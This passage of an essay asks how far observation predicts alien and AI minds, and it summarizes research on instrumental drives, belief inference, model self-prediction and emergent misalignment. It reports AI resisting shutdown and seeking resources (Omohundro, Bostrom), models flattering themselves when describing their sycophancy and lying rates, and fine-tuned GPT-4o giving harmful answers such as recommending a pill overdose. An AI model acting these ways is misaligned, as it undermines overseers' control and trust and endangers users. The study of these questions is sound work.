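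The famous exception is Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion of New Jersey as live news. Later researchers concluded that most listeners recognized the program as fiction, although newspapers had reported mass hysteria. One sociologist estimated that perhaps tens of thousands of people panicked, far fewer than the millions in popular accounts. Some of what newspapers called panic, such as sealing windows against poison gas, was sensible for people who believed the story. But even a small minority can do a lot of damage. After a version of the play aired in Quito, Ecuador, in 1949, a mob burned down the radio station, and the *New York Times* reported 15 deaths.

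These cases suggest that people's reactions depend partly on how far away the aliens seem to be. Lowell's Martians stayed on Mars, while Welles's broadcast described Martians marching on New York. Harrison therefore expects people to react calmly to a radio signal alone, though this could change quickly if someone claimed to have deciphered a message.

Scientists have had false alarms too. In 1967, astronomers at Cambridge detected radio pulses so regular that for about three weeks they seriously considered an alien source. Two of them discussed telling the Royal Society before publishing, and one researcher thought about burning the results. The source was a pulsar, a rapidly spinning dead star. NASA scientists who believed they had found fossils in a Martian meteorite kept their work quiet for almost three years, until a leak in 1996 forced the agency to announce it eight days early. A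 real discovery would therefore probably bring secrecy, leaks and disagreement among experts.

People would probably also fill the gaps in their knowledge of aliens with familiar ideas. Harrison says that people who had never seen a sailing ship might take one for a strange fish, a swimming god or a floating house. He expects us to interpret aliens similarly, through our own hopes and prejudices, and to look for support from people who already agree with us.

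Most of these false alarms happened in the United States or Britain, and several lasted only days or weeks. So they are better evidence of how people in those countries would first react than of how the whole world would live with the knowledge for decades. For long-term effects, Harrison looks to the spread of ideas such as Copernicus's and Darwin's, and suggests that the full impact of contact might take centuries to appear. But those ideas changed people's beliefs because of what they implied about our place in nature, and nobody knows what an alien message would contain.

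## What can be predicted about a mind nobody has observed?

The conquest of Mexico can't show what aliens would want, because they may have none of the motives that drove Cortés. To predict anything about a mind nobody has met, a forecaster needs a cause that would shape both that mind and ours. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such causes. Some would apply only to organisms that evolved, and others to anything that solves problems or has goals.

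### Would aliens have evolved?

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, who studies how wolves and dolphins communicate, thinks natural selection must have shaped any complex form of life. In a 2021 *Quanta Magazine* interview, *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, he argues that complex life can't appear all at once, so it must build up from simple life. The only known way this can happen is if useful changes persist and harmful ones disappear.

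Life elsewhere might develop through some mechanism other than natural selection that nobody has thought of. In Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), Kershenbaum admits that this is an uncomfortable position, but says nobody has proposed such a "Mechanism B" with any theoretical basis. He also argues that selection will occur wherever living things vary, pass on their differences, and survive or reproduce better because of some of them. These conditions are so general that life on most planets would probably meet them even if a Mechanism B existed.

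We can predict little about behavior from selection alone, so Kershenbaum needs a second premise, that most problems have only a few good solutions. Wings evolved separately in birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects because there are few ways to move through a fluid. He thinks the same is true of some behavior. A dolphin's whistle, slowed down, sounds rather like a wolf's howl, probably because both have to carry information over long distances through surroundings that distort sound. A species that builds radio telescopes must be able to share many ideas, so it probably has something like language.

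Kershenbaum expects aliens to cooperate when both sides benefit, but he is less sure that they would favor their children or siblings. Animals on Earth often help their relatives because relatives share genes, and nobody knows what aliens have instead of genes.

Kershenbaum's argument can also rule out some imagined minds. In Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, a vast cloud of gas in space is far more intelligent than any human. Kershenbaum asks what less intelligent cloud it evolved from, and how being a little cleverer helped that earlier cloud survive.

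### How often has intelligence evolved on Earth?

If intelligence, too, can work well in only a few ways, it should have evolved more than once. Crows and their relatives are one test. Their ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago, but according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the sense of time, these birds resemble great apes in planning for the future and remembering particular events.

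Biologists long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited the brain circuits for such abilities from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. Birds have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. But in the 1960s, Harvey Karten found similar circuits in a region of the bird brain and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that this region and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately.

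Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports studies that combined both approaches. One team tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits of birds and mammals looked very similar, but they developed at different times, in different orders and in different places. Another team found that birds and mammals build these circuits from different types of neuron. This is the best evidence yet that the circuits evolved separately. But birds and mammals did inherit some of the same parts, including the neurons that quiet other neurons, so crows are not a fully independent test.

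Octopuses and cuttlefish are a good test of what can be predicted about an unfamiliar mind, since their ancestors separated from ours more than 550 million years ago. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from aquariums. Cuttlefish can remember the circumstances in which they learned something. Yet most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring.

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) warn against assuming that animals think alike because they solve similar problems. They cite an experiment in which researchers performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey. How well the monkeys predicted the result depended on how their own thumbs worked. If thinking is tied to the body this closely, knowing that an alien is intelligent won't tell us how things appear to it, which we need to know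 to predict what it will do next.

Barton and Barrett also point out that octopuses and their relatives are mostly solitary and short-lived, unlike large-brained vertebrates. This is a problem for anyone who expects intelligent aliens to be sociable. Kershenbaum thinks human intelligence evolved largely to manage social relationships, but octopuses can solve problems despite having few such relationships. He could reply that octopuses lack technology such as radio telescopes, which takes cooperation to build.

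No other animal builds them either. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* notes that elephants, whales, capuchin monkeys and some birds independently evolved abilities much like those of apes, whereas human-type intelligence appeared late and only once. We can't tell from this how often it appears on other planets, because even if it evolved on only one planet in a billion, anyone asking the question would live on such a planet.

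### Would evolution turn out the same way twice?

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life could be replayed, the result would be totally different. Many kinds of animal lived 500 million years ago, and he believed luck largely decided which of them left descendants.

*Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes an experiment in which 115 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* adapted to a higher temperature for 2,000 generations. They acquired more than 1,000 different mutations, but most seemed to affect the same two systems in the cell. So the general solution was much easier to predict than the exact mutation.

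A longer experiment gives Gould more support. Richard Lenski started twelve populations from a single strain of *E. coli* in 1988 and has kept them in identical conditions ever since (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). They live on a small amount of glucose, in flasks that also contain plenty of citrate, which they at first couldn't use as food. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use it. After 30 years, it was still the only one (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*). Someone who knew that the citrate was there and would be useful still couldn't have predicted which population would use it, or whether any would.

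Repeated evolution can also mislead us about causes. Many animals in snowy places are white, apparently for camouflage. But Orgogozo points out that the snow flea, which also lives on snow, is black, perhaps because it needs the sun's warmth and has few predators. Someone who knew only that an alien lived on snow might confidently predict the wrong color.

Kershenbaum thinks that if evolution ran again, the details would differ, but the same solutions would recur wherever physics or the logic of evolution allows only one. That seems right for wings, which have evolved four times. He also thinks any species that builds radios needs language and technology, but the evidence for this is weaker because we know of only one such species.

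### What if aliens have redesigned themselves?

Kershenbaum expects any aliens we meet to be more advanced than we are, but in his book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* he predicts that they will probably still have families and pets, and read and write books. Hanson objects in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* that natural selection may have stopped shaping such aliens long before we meet them. He expects that within a thousand years our descendants will have designed most of their lasting features. Aliens millions of years ahead of us could have changed themselves far more.

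Hanson accepts that these aliens probably had ancestors somewhat like us, who hunted or were hunted, lived in groups and learned to speak, but this prediction is only about their past.

Kershenbaum's book includes the reply that even designed beings would compete with one another, so game theory would still limit what they do. Hanson agrees about the competition but points out that most of the book's predictions come from natural selection on Earth, not from competition in general. Predicting behavior with game theory also requires knowing what the players want. Selection might continue among designed beings if some designs made more copies of themselves than others, but it would favor the designs that spread fastest, and those would not necessarily keep pets.

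When Hanson published his criticism, Kershenbaum replied that they didn't disagree much and that, as a zoologist, he had devoted only one chapter to life after biology.

### Would aliens count and see objects?

Some predictions don't depend on how a mind came to exist. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that every problem solver has limited time, space and materials, and that these limits would push aliens toward some of our basic concepts.

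A mind needs the idea of an object to learn from experience. If a scene has 50 features that can each be present or absent, there are 2^50 possible combinations, or more than a quadrillion. A mind that treated every combination as new would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn. It has to group features that go together, and Minsky thinks this is what we do when we see objects. To act well, it also needs an idea of cause, so that it can work out which features its actions can change. And it needs goals to decide how to spend its time.

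Minsky based his argument about numbers on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They examined the simplest possible computer programs, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, over and over, which is a basic form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple procedures will find counting long before it finds an alternative.

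He adds that nobody can change only a small part of arithmetic. Suppose aliens had no number 4 and said that two plus two is 5. Then 5 would have to be even, and so would 7 and 9. Once they had made everything consistent, they would have our arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

The experiment is suggestive, but brains don't try out programs in order of length, and which programs count as simplest depends partly on how one writes them. Even some humans don't count exactly, such as the Pirahã people of Brazil, who have no words for exact numbers. Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and says they may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still worry about survival and controlling their surroundings.

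The philosopher Nicholas Rescher doubted that aliens would share our science. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he argues that science depends on the bodies, senses and societies of the beings who do it, as well as on the laws of nature. For example, a species living in a dark ocean under thick ice might know a great deal about currents and chemical traces but never learn that stars exist. Rescher also thinks that intelligent beings need not develop science at all.

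Aliens who send radio signals must have some grasp of electromagnetism, but they may not share our theory of it. People built working steam engines more than a century before anyone worked out the laws of thermodynamics. The physicist Daniel Whiteson raises the same possibility in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, and writes that a different alien physics would mean our theories are less objective and universal than we often believe.

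Minsky and Rescher disagree less than they seem to, because Minsky's case is strongest for very simple ideas and Rescher is talking about elaborate theories. Minsky accepts that his argument must fail at some point, since complicated things can vary in many ways. We can reasonably expect aliens with advanced technology to count and keep track of objects, but we have much less reason to expect their theories to resemble the ones in our textbooks. We also couldn't infer what they want from their ability to count or from their physics.

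### What would almost any mind want?

A forecaster who knows a player's goal can often predict how a game will end without predicting the moves, but the forecaster doesn't know the goal of a mind nobody has observed. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that we can still predict some of what such a mind will try to do, because certain things help with almost any goal. His example was a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took care to prevent it, he thought, the robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and would try to acquire more resources, because more computing power would help it win.

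Nick Bostrom defends two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might want only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring resources. The machine calculating pi, for example, would need computers and electricity.

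Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. If we know nothing about its goals and treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely, the agent does better by staying on in three quarters of the rankings, because being switched off comes first in only a quarter. If staying on leads to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, the agent does better by staying on in 99% of the rankings. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

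But evolution gives animals a narrow range of goals, and designers try to give machines particular ones, so real goals aren't drawn at random from every possible ranking. A machine whose only goal is to finish a task by noon has no reason to keep itself running after noon. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep their options open, but he found no such tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines are likely to cause a catastrophe.

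In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) similarly judged Omohundro's paper to be much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

Other critics reject the orthogonality thesis, arguing that if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and care about, very intelligent minds should come to want similar things. Bostrom replies that a machine could be extremely good at predicting, planning and choosing means without being moved by such truths. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that this reply relies on a narrow meaning of intelligence. In their view, people who fear superintelligence assume a machine that can think about anything, and such a machine could also think about whether its goals are worth having. But it might examine its goals and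 keep them. Kershenbaum writes that the more intelligent a being is, the less likely it is to destroy and dominate "out of fear". Even if he is right, a machine might still destroy for other reasons, such as taking apart a planet for its metal.

Bostrom's theses imply that an unknown mind's means are easier to predict than its ends. We might expect it to protect itself and gather resources but have no idea what it would do with them. Bostrom acknowledges that we also couldn't say how it would do either. For example, self-preservation might lead a weak agent surrounded by stronger ones to be helpful, but lead a strong agent to remove every possible threat.

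Orthogonality is also only a claim about what is possible. It means we can't infer kindness from intelligence, but it doesn't make cruel or bizarre goals likely. To estimate how likely they are, we have to know where a machine's goals came from. Bostrom suggests two other ways to predict those goals. The designers may have succeeded in giving the machine the goals they intended, or it may have inherited human goals because it began as a copy of a human brain.

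### Could a mind be too strange to recognize?

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could understand people whose language was completely unknown to us. We would need to know what they believe to work out what their words mean, and vice versa. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he argued that we can only start by assuming that they are mostly right and mostly consistent by our own standards. If they say the same word whenever it rains, we suppose that they believe it is raining and that the word means rain. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

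Davidson's view allows us to find people mistaken. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar two-masted sailing boat, he may have misjudged the position of a mast or may use the word "yawl" differently. We can consider either explanation because we already agree with him about boats, masts and much else. If we could find no such agreement, we would have no reason to think he was talking about boats.

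Davidson went further in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), arguing that any evidence that we could never interpret a creature's activity would also be evidence that the activity wasn't language. If he is right, it makes no sense to suppose that aliens might have a language we couldn't translate even in principle. Minsky similarly thinks it makes no sense to call storms and streams intelligent if we can't say how their supposed intelligence resembles ours.

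The philosopher Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world in which nobody ever develops beyond the mental age of nine. These people could not understand Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, even with a teacher, but the theory would still be true and other minds could grasp it. There may likewise be beings who can grasp truths that we cannot.

Nagel seems to have the better argument. Davidson gives good reasons to think that we can identify a mind only by making sense of what it does. To conclude that minds we can't make sense of don't exist, we would also have to assume that having a mind means being understandable to us, which would make the existence of alien minds depend on how clever humans are. So the principle of charity limits only which minds we can identify.

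Anyone who manages to interpret an alien will find it largely rational, because the method of interpretation requires it. That finding would be no evidence that most alien minds are rational. It would become useful evidence only if the interpretation also correctly predicted what the alien did next, as Dennett requires of anyone who treats a system as rational.

### Which aliens could we find?

In *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, the psychologists Döbler and Carbon (2024) base predictions on our limited ability to detect aliens. Their subject, exopsychology, covers both how extraterrestrials might think and how people imagine them. They propose three compatibility requirements.

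Any living thing has to keep its own state compatible with the demands of its body and its surroundings, or it dies. Life that produces technosignatures, signs of technology that we could detect from far away, also needs the ability to manipulate materials and an environment that permits it. Kershenbaum gives the example of dolphins, which are highly intelligent but have no hands. He thinks they will never develop technology. Döbler and Carbon add that technology on this scale probably requires beings that coordinate their work and pass on knowledge, though they don't specify what kind of society that would be.

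The third requirement is that the aliens think and behave in ways compatible with how we search. A radio telescope would miss a civilization that never used radio, however advanced it was.

These requirements apply only to the aliens we might find. If we detect a signal, we can be fairly confident that its senders can shape materials and share knowledge, because otherwise they couldn't have sent it. As Kershenbaum puts it, "we're condemned to find life that's like us". But that life might resemble us only in the abilities needed to build a transmitter.

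Döbler and Carbon also distinguish admissible from inadmissible anthropocentrism. They consider it admissible to start from human beings, the only technological species we know, and ask what made our behavior possible, but inadmissible to assume that aliens will do something merely because we did. They accuse the astrophysicist Michael Hart of making this assumption. Hart argued in 1975 that at least one other species would probably colonize space as humans have colonized the Earth. He concluded that there are no other civilizations in our galaxy, because nobody has colonized it.

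Hart's argument needs only one such species, which makes it stronger than a claim about what aliens typically do. If each civilization independently has a 1% chance of colonizing the galaxy, then among 1,000 civilizations at least one almost certainly will. Among ten, the chance is only about 10%. But nobody knows how many civilizations there have been, and we can't estimate each one's chance from human history. People colonized islands and continents that they could reach within a lifetime and live on when they arrived, and another star may meet neither condition.

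## How far does watching an AI system let us predict what it will do next?

People can watch an AI system as closely as they like, which they can't do with aliens. A researcher can put thousands of questions to a copy of a language model, change one word and ask them all again. This makes an AI system much easier to predict than an alien, as long as conditions stay roughly the same. When conditions change, a record of past behavior may fit several different forecasts.

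### What a perfect record leaves open

Bellot and colleagues asked how much an observer can work out from an agent's behavior alone, and gave the observer nearly every advantage. They assumed that the agent always chooses the act it expects to turn out best, and that it knows how often each choice succeeds in the environment where it learned. They also assumed that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has unlimited records of its choices and their results.

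One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients fall into five equally common kinds, two of which naturally have blood pressure in a certain range.

| Kind of patient | Naturally in the range? | Treatment 0 works? | Treatment 1 works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
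| 5 | No | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system chooses treatment 1. Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure in the range. Which treatment will it choose?

In the records, treatment 1 always worked among the 40% of patients who were already in the range, while treatment 0 worked half the time. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit the records equally well. An agent with the first set expects treatment 1 to work for 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20%. An agent with the second expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The two agents would have behaved identically until now, but they will choose different treatments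 for the new patients.

The preference gap is the success rate the agent expects from one treatment minus the rate it expects from the other. To find the lowest gap that fits the records, the observer assumes the worst about every patient who wasn't naturally in the range:

lowest gap = (share in the range and helped by this treatment) − (share in the range and helped by the other) − (share outside the range)

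The lowest gap is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8 for treatment 0. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one's lowest gap is above zero, so here the observer can rule out neither. The agent is therefore not even weakly predictable, let alone strongly predictable.

The result depends on how much of the new situation resembles the old one. If 80% of patients had naturally been in the range, and their success rates had been the same, treatment 1's lowest gap would have been 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The observer could then be certain the agent would not choose treatment 0.

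Without any records, the gap in favor of treatment 1 could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. With the records, we can be certain only that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. A forecaster might still reasonably bet on treatment 1, assuming that patients on the drug will respond like patients who were already in the range. But that assumption comes from knowing something about medicine, and watching the agent doesn't support it.

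Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the agent learns that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, its past behavior rules out nothing. More information about the change can help, though not always enough. If the system moves to a hospital for older patients, 90% of whom are in the range, the lowest gaps that Bellot and colleagues can guarantee are −0.55 and −1. Records from several environments narrow the possibilities further, especially if somebody has already tried part of the change in one of them.

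Less ideal agents are harder to predict. If the medical system's beliefs match the real success rates only approximately, the lowest possible gaps fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88 in one calculation. The system may also have learned to pursue its own measure of health instead of the official one. If its measure counts at least 90% of officially successful treatments as successes, the observer can be sure that the gaps are no lower than −0.64 and −0.82. The records are useless if nobody knows how the two measures are related.

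Some of an agent's beliefs stay hidden however long we watch it. For example, to judge whether an agent means to treat two groups of patients fairly, we might ask whether it believes a patient would have fared differently as a member of the other group. Bellot and colleagues proved that any pattern of behavior is compatible with the agent not believing this.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

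The observer of the medical system can't tell which beliefs it holds because two sets fit its behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested Dennett's intentional stance experimentally by checking whether an observer can infer a language model's belief from some of its answers and use that belief to predict the others.

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would give the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked three questions about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

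The researchers assumed that a model had a single degree of belief between 0 and 1 about each case, and that a stronger belief could only make a "yes" decision more likely. They estimated this number from the model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict its decisions. They also estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and had an R² between 0.6 and 0.9. The predictions scored much lower for less capable models, whose decisions followed the estimated belief only weakly. Allowing two separate beliefs per case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

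Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least one in three, asked whether to screen when missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. In all three versions, the model should switch from "no" to "yes" when it puts the chance of disease at one third. Weaker models changed their answers with the wording, and often required more certainty before they would bet. The strongest models showed little of either effect. Their answers also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the method without one type of wording or one of the three areas, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

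These results don't contradict the theorem, because the changes are much milder than the ones that keep the observer from predicting the agent in the theorem. The observer has already seen the model answer other questions about the same patient, and the prompt often tells the model exactly what counts as a good decision. In the medical example, by contrast, the observer has to know what the agent believes would happen to patients whose blood pressure a drug had altered, and none of the agent's earlier choices depended on that belief.

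A model's belief can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out several separate lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Watching one copy of a model therefore helps predict what another copy will do, but usually less than watching that other copy itself.

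### Does a model know how it will behave?

An observer who can't infer what a model would do could ask it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried this with nine models, three of which they ran both with and without extra reasoning. They used nine tests of behaviors such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each test measures how often a model does something in many situations. The sycophancy test, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with academic subjects as the situations.

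The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates across situations. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no better than chance.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's behavior in newly written, similar scenarios | 0.14 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
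| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). This comparison somewhat favors the other models, because Blandfort and Pawar averaged their answers, which cancels out some errors. But models did no worse when asked about AI agents in general than about themselves, and a model's answers about itself matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The models seem to have learned roughly how AI assistants behave, but little about how they differ from one another.

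When models answered differently about themselves than about AI agents in general, their answers mostly made them look better. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections in any subject. The most advanced models in the study weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though the data can't exclude a small improvement. Training a model on its own record taught it to predict the behavior in that record. But the training also changed the model's behavior, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before.

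Watching a model in similar scenarios scored surprisingly low, since this method relies on behavior instead of promises. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a description of each test, and even small differences from the real test may have changed what the models did. The method scored much higher, 0.56, on a test of whether AI agents would act against their employers.

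Smolin and Wilder found that a strong model's stated probability predicted its decisions very well. For the best models, this one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Smolin and Wilder asked each model about a patient or a game and then had it make decisions about the same one, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models to describe their own habits across many situations. So to predict what a strong model will do, it is more useful to ask what it thinks about the case in front of it than to ask how it usually behaves.

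### How do people generalize from a model's answers?

Most people judge what an AI system can do from a few answers, without running tests like these. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed how this can make a better model less useful. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic and uses it only for that. The same user sees the second solve a hard problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The first model then answers every question correctly, while the second, which can do more, answers only two thirds correctly.

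Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments to study how people generalize. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change it.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate these judgments and compared its expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If users trusted a model whenever they thought it was more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. If users needed to be 99% sure, which made misplaced trust count far more heavily, GPT-4 came last. But all the scores at that level lay between 0.379 and 0.392, so the ranking matters less than the poor fit across all eight models. The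 models are also old now. One of them, Llama 2 70B, correctly answered a question about soccer players swapping positions but failed an almost identical one.

People seem to assume that an AI system, like a person, is either generally good or generally bad at things. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which an error on an easy task lowered people's opinion of a model's accuracy more than an error on a hard one. The assumption is sensible when judging people, because someone who can't add is unlikely to know calculus.

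The same habit affects forecasts of what AI systems will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

People also can't fully rely on their sense of how predictable a system is. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people predict the output of a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable it felt, but not how well people predicted it. Making the program more random worsened people's predictions without making it feel less predictable. Still, people who found the program more predictable did tend to predict it better.

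### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, but some tasks that are easy for people are still hard for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the exam can show which easy questions models fail, but not how often they fail at easy tasks in general.

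The five best of the eighteen models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. People answering on their own got 91% right on the original questions, which made up a quarter of the set and which the researchers used to make the rest. The best models are therefore at least as accurate as a typical person, but they make different mistakes. Across nineteen types of question, models tended to do better on the types that people found harder, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two groups' accuracy. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest areas, though people found both very easy. Visual mistakes caused about 73% of the models' wrong answers.

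Other mistakes came from familiarity. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model answered a well-known version of a question and missed a detail the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle after its main condition had been changed. As in the medical example, a thousand correct answers to the original riddle can't show whether a model is reading the riddle or remembering it.

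The exam also tests how well one success predicts another. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four versions, changing names, layout or small details while keeping the difficulty about the same. They counted how often a model got all four versions right on every one of four tries. By this measure, the average for the top five models fell to 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Some of the drop comes from answers that vary between tries, but about half comes from versions that a model got wrong every time.

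Failing one version was only weak evidence that a model would fail the other three. For the top twelve models, most of the sets with any mistake had mistakes in just one version. Other models' failures on exactly the same question were more informative, as in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. In one set of spatial puzzles, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few failures. No one could have predicted which version was hard just from how similar the four were.

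### Did anyone foresee emergent misalignment?

Ordinary users may lack experience with AI, but one of the best-known discoveries about language models surprised researchers too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then asked the model about other subjects. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose Hitler and other Nazis. It sometimes told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills.

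Owain Evans, who led the research, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the team found this by accident. They were studying whether models can describe their own habits, and noticed that the model trained on insecure code rated itself as badly aligned with human values. Jan Betley asked it open-ended questions to check whether it was right. The model gave seriously harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set and 6% of the time on a set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of answers.

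Before publication, the team described the experiment to researchers who didn't know the outcome, to check whether the result was obvious. When some people later said it was, Evans replied that these researchers had not expected it, according to *On Emergent Misalignment*. He later told 80,000 Hours, another podcast, that the check had been "a little survey" and that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

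The survey is good evidence that people who call the result obvious are judging with hindsight. It is weaker evidence that researchers are bad at predicting such experiments, because the team asked about a result that had already surprised them. A fair test would collect forecasts for many planned experiments and count the correct ones too.

Emergent misalignment also falls outside the theorem by Bellot and colleagues, which assumes that the agent stays the same when its environment changes. Here, training changed the agent itself. Thousands of harmless answers from the original GPT-4o accurately reflected how that model behaved, but researchers couldn't have used them to predict how it would respond to new training.

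Evans suggests that hiding security holes from a beginner is malicious, so training a model to do it made the model more likely to behave maliciously in general. This is supported by the fact that models stayed almost entirely normal when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. But the explanation may be incomplete. *Position* (2026) reports training models on harmless but unusual preferences about either aesthetics or bodily waste. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, about the same share as an earlier study found after training on insecure code.

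These small percentages are hard to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate depends on which model judges the answers, the threshold for calling an answer misaligned and which questions the researchers ask. Two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in very different ways. A forecast of "5% misaligned" could therefore be correct but of little use for predicting what a model will do.

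Researchers have since tried to predict emergent misalignment from the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that rates a dataset from 0 to 100 on several features, such as whether it teaches a consistent bad character and whether the bad behavior looks deliberate. Researchers identified these features by studying known cases, so the method may work well for similar datasets but miss new cases that have a different cause.

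### Is "AI" one reference class?

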